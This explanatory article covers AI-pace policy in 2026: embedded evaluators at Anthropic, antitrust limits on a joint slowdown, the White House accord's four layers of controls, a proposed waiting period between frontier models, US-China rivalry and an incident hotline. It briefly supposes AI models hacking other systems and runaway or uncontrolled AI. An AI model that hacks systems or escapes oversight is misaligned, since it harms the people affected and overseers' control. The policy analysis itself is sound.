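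Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. A regulator chooses the bank examiners and has legal power over the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have them there than not, and wants Anthropic to add more as its models become more capable.

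By early December, Mowshowitz thought the companies were doing something useful but had not delivered the full employee-like access they had promised. He attributed this mostly to the difficulty and expense of protecting trade secrets rather than to bad faith.

Trade secrets make a slowdown particularly hard to verify. To confirm that Anthropic has slowed down, a competitor would want to know how much computing power the company uses and what it is training, which Anthropic wants to keep secret from competitors. An evaluator such as METR could see the figures and publish only a conclusion, as a financial auditor does, but competitors would have to trust METR, and METR would need access to the right figures.

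### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A court might treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, even if the companies' motive was safety. Amodei therefore asked for antitrust waivers. Altman replied the next day that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work on common safety standards.

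A company can admit outside evaluators, publish its safety rules or delay its own model without making a deal with its competitors. But if OpenAI promises to delay a model on condition that Google does the same, the two have made an agreement, and their lawyers will worry that it violates antitrust law. A law that limits every company avoids this problem because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other.

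#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed, as did Nvidia. Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page document describes four layers of controls:

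1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

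None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an auditor who suits it. The first layer is, however, a direct response to the attack on Hugging Face.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Amodei called the document only "a start", but Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took Sacks to mean that the job was done.

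The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They can discuss coordination at these meetings, which the president has approved, but his signature on a voluntary accord doesn't change antitrust law.

### How would anyone measure the pace?

A rule against developing AI too fast needs some way to measure speed. Benchmark scores are a poor measure because developers can train for a test. Limits on computing power miss improvements in software, which are the main concern if AI is doing the research.

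*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a federal law. Three would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two are pacing and a speed limit meant to rule out full recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, companies would have to wait after training a new frontier model before using it for research on later models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait that exempts safety research.

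He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor, and an inspector can enforce it by checking little more than dates.

Some simple arithmetic shows how such a limit would work. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build a new model once it can use the previous one. With a 60-day wait, each cycle takes 150 days instead of 90. If AI later cuts the building time to 14 days, the same wait makes each cycle 74 days instead of 14. The table shows the number of cycles in a year:

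| Building time | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

A 60-day wait removes about 40% of the cycles when building is slow and about 80% when it is fast. That is a good property for a speed limit, because it slows development much less in ordinary times than during an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's 14-day wait would still allow 13 cycles a year in the fast case, more than three times as many as the company could manage today under these assumptions.

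The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working during the wait. A company could also try to avoid the limit by releasing a series of small updates, none of which counted as a new frontier model, or by describing ordinary research as safety work. A regulator would have to define "new frontier model" and "safety work", and the evaluators inside the company would have to check how the company applied those definitions.

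#### Would the rest of the law work?

Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also thinks that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. This position addresses the fear that AI companies want inspections in exchange for immunity. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that risk assessments would constrain a company that didn't take them seriously. Anthropic already writes one document to comply with California's law and another under its own safety policy, which suggests that a legal report could easily become a formality.

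#### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment first, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company is also holding back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

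Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If Anthropic loses its lead because of the delay and no competitor also slows down, other companies may decide that caution isn't worthwhile.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors would punish any company that slowed down.

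### What if China keeps going?

When Trump signed the accord, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there probably wouldn't be a second place. If he's right, a country that slows down alone risks losing everything. But if the winner can't control what it has built, coming first may be no better than coming second.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months, and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies continue as before. After 18 months, the American companies have made nine months of progress and the Chinese companies have caught up. The slowdown has gained nine months, the same as the original lead. Unless China slows down too, the United States can't gain more time than its lead without falling behind, however it paces the slowdown.

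If American models improved more slowly, China might also slow down somewhat without intending to, because its developers would have less to copy. They can learn from American models through distillation, for example, which means training a model on another model's answers. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly if China would have to advance the frontier alone. But stealing a leading model's weights could eliminate that lead immediately, so Anthropic's security work also matters for controlling the pace of development.

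#### Does the plan amount to containment?

Amodei's main answer is to make it harder for China to catch up. He wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect American models from theft, and stop unauthorised distillation. In the November essay, he asks the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

To the Chinese government, this looks a lot like containment. China would have to accept limits on its AI while the United States kept it short of chips, which would make its second place permanent. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for weaker export controls in return, and an American government that had promised to keep them tight would have little else to offer. Tight controls could therefore give American companies more time to slow down but also make an agreement with China harder to reach.

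China would still have a reason to negotiate. If an American company lost control of a very powerful system, the damage would spread beyond the United States, so slowing frontier development there would make China safer too. That reason is stronger if Chinese leaders believe in the danger, and weaker if they suspect the warnings are an excuse to keep China behind.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* responds to an earlier proposal by Amodei and argues that coordination among democracies can't manage a risk this large. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI capability. It suggests borrowing methods from arms control, which had to work between countries that didn't trust each other. But checking what a data centre is doing is harder than counting missiles was, and inspectors who look closely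 enough to be sure may also learn valuable secrets.

#### The incident hotline

So far the US and Chinese governments have taken a much smaller step. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced measures to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote.

A hotline between two governments could stop one from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate cyberattack by the other, though it doesn't limit what anyone builds. It might also build some trust, since a country that reports its own failures shows that it takes them seriously.

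The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.
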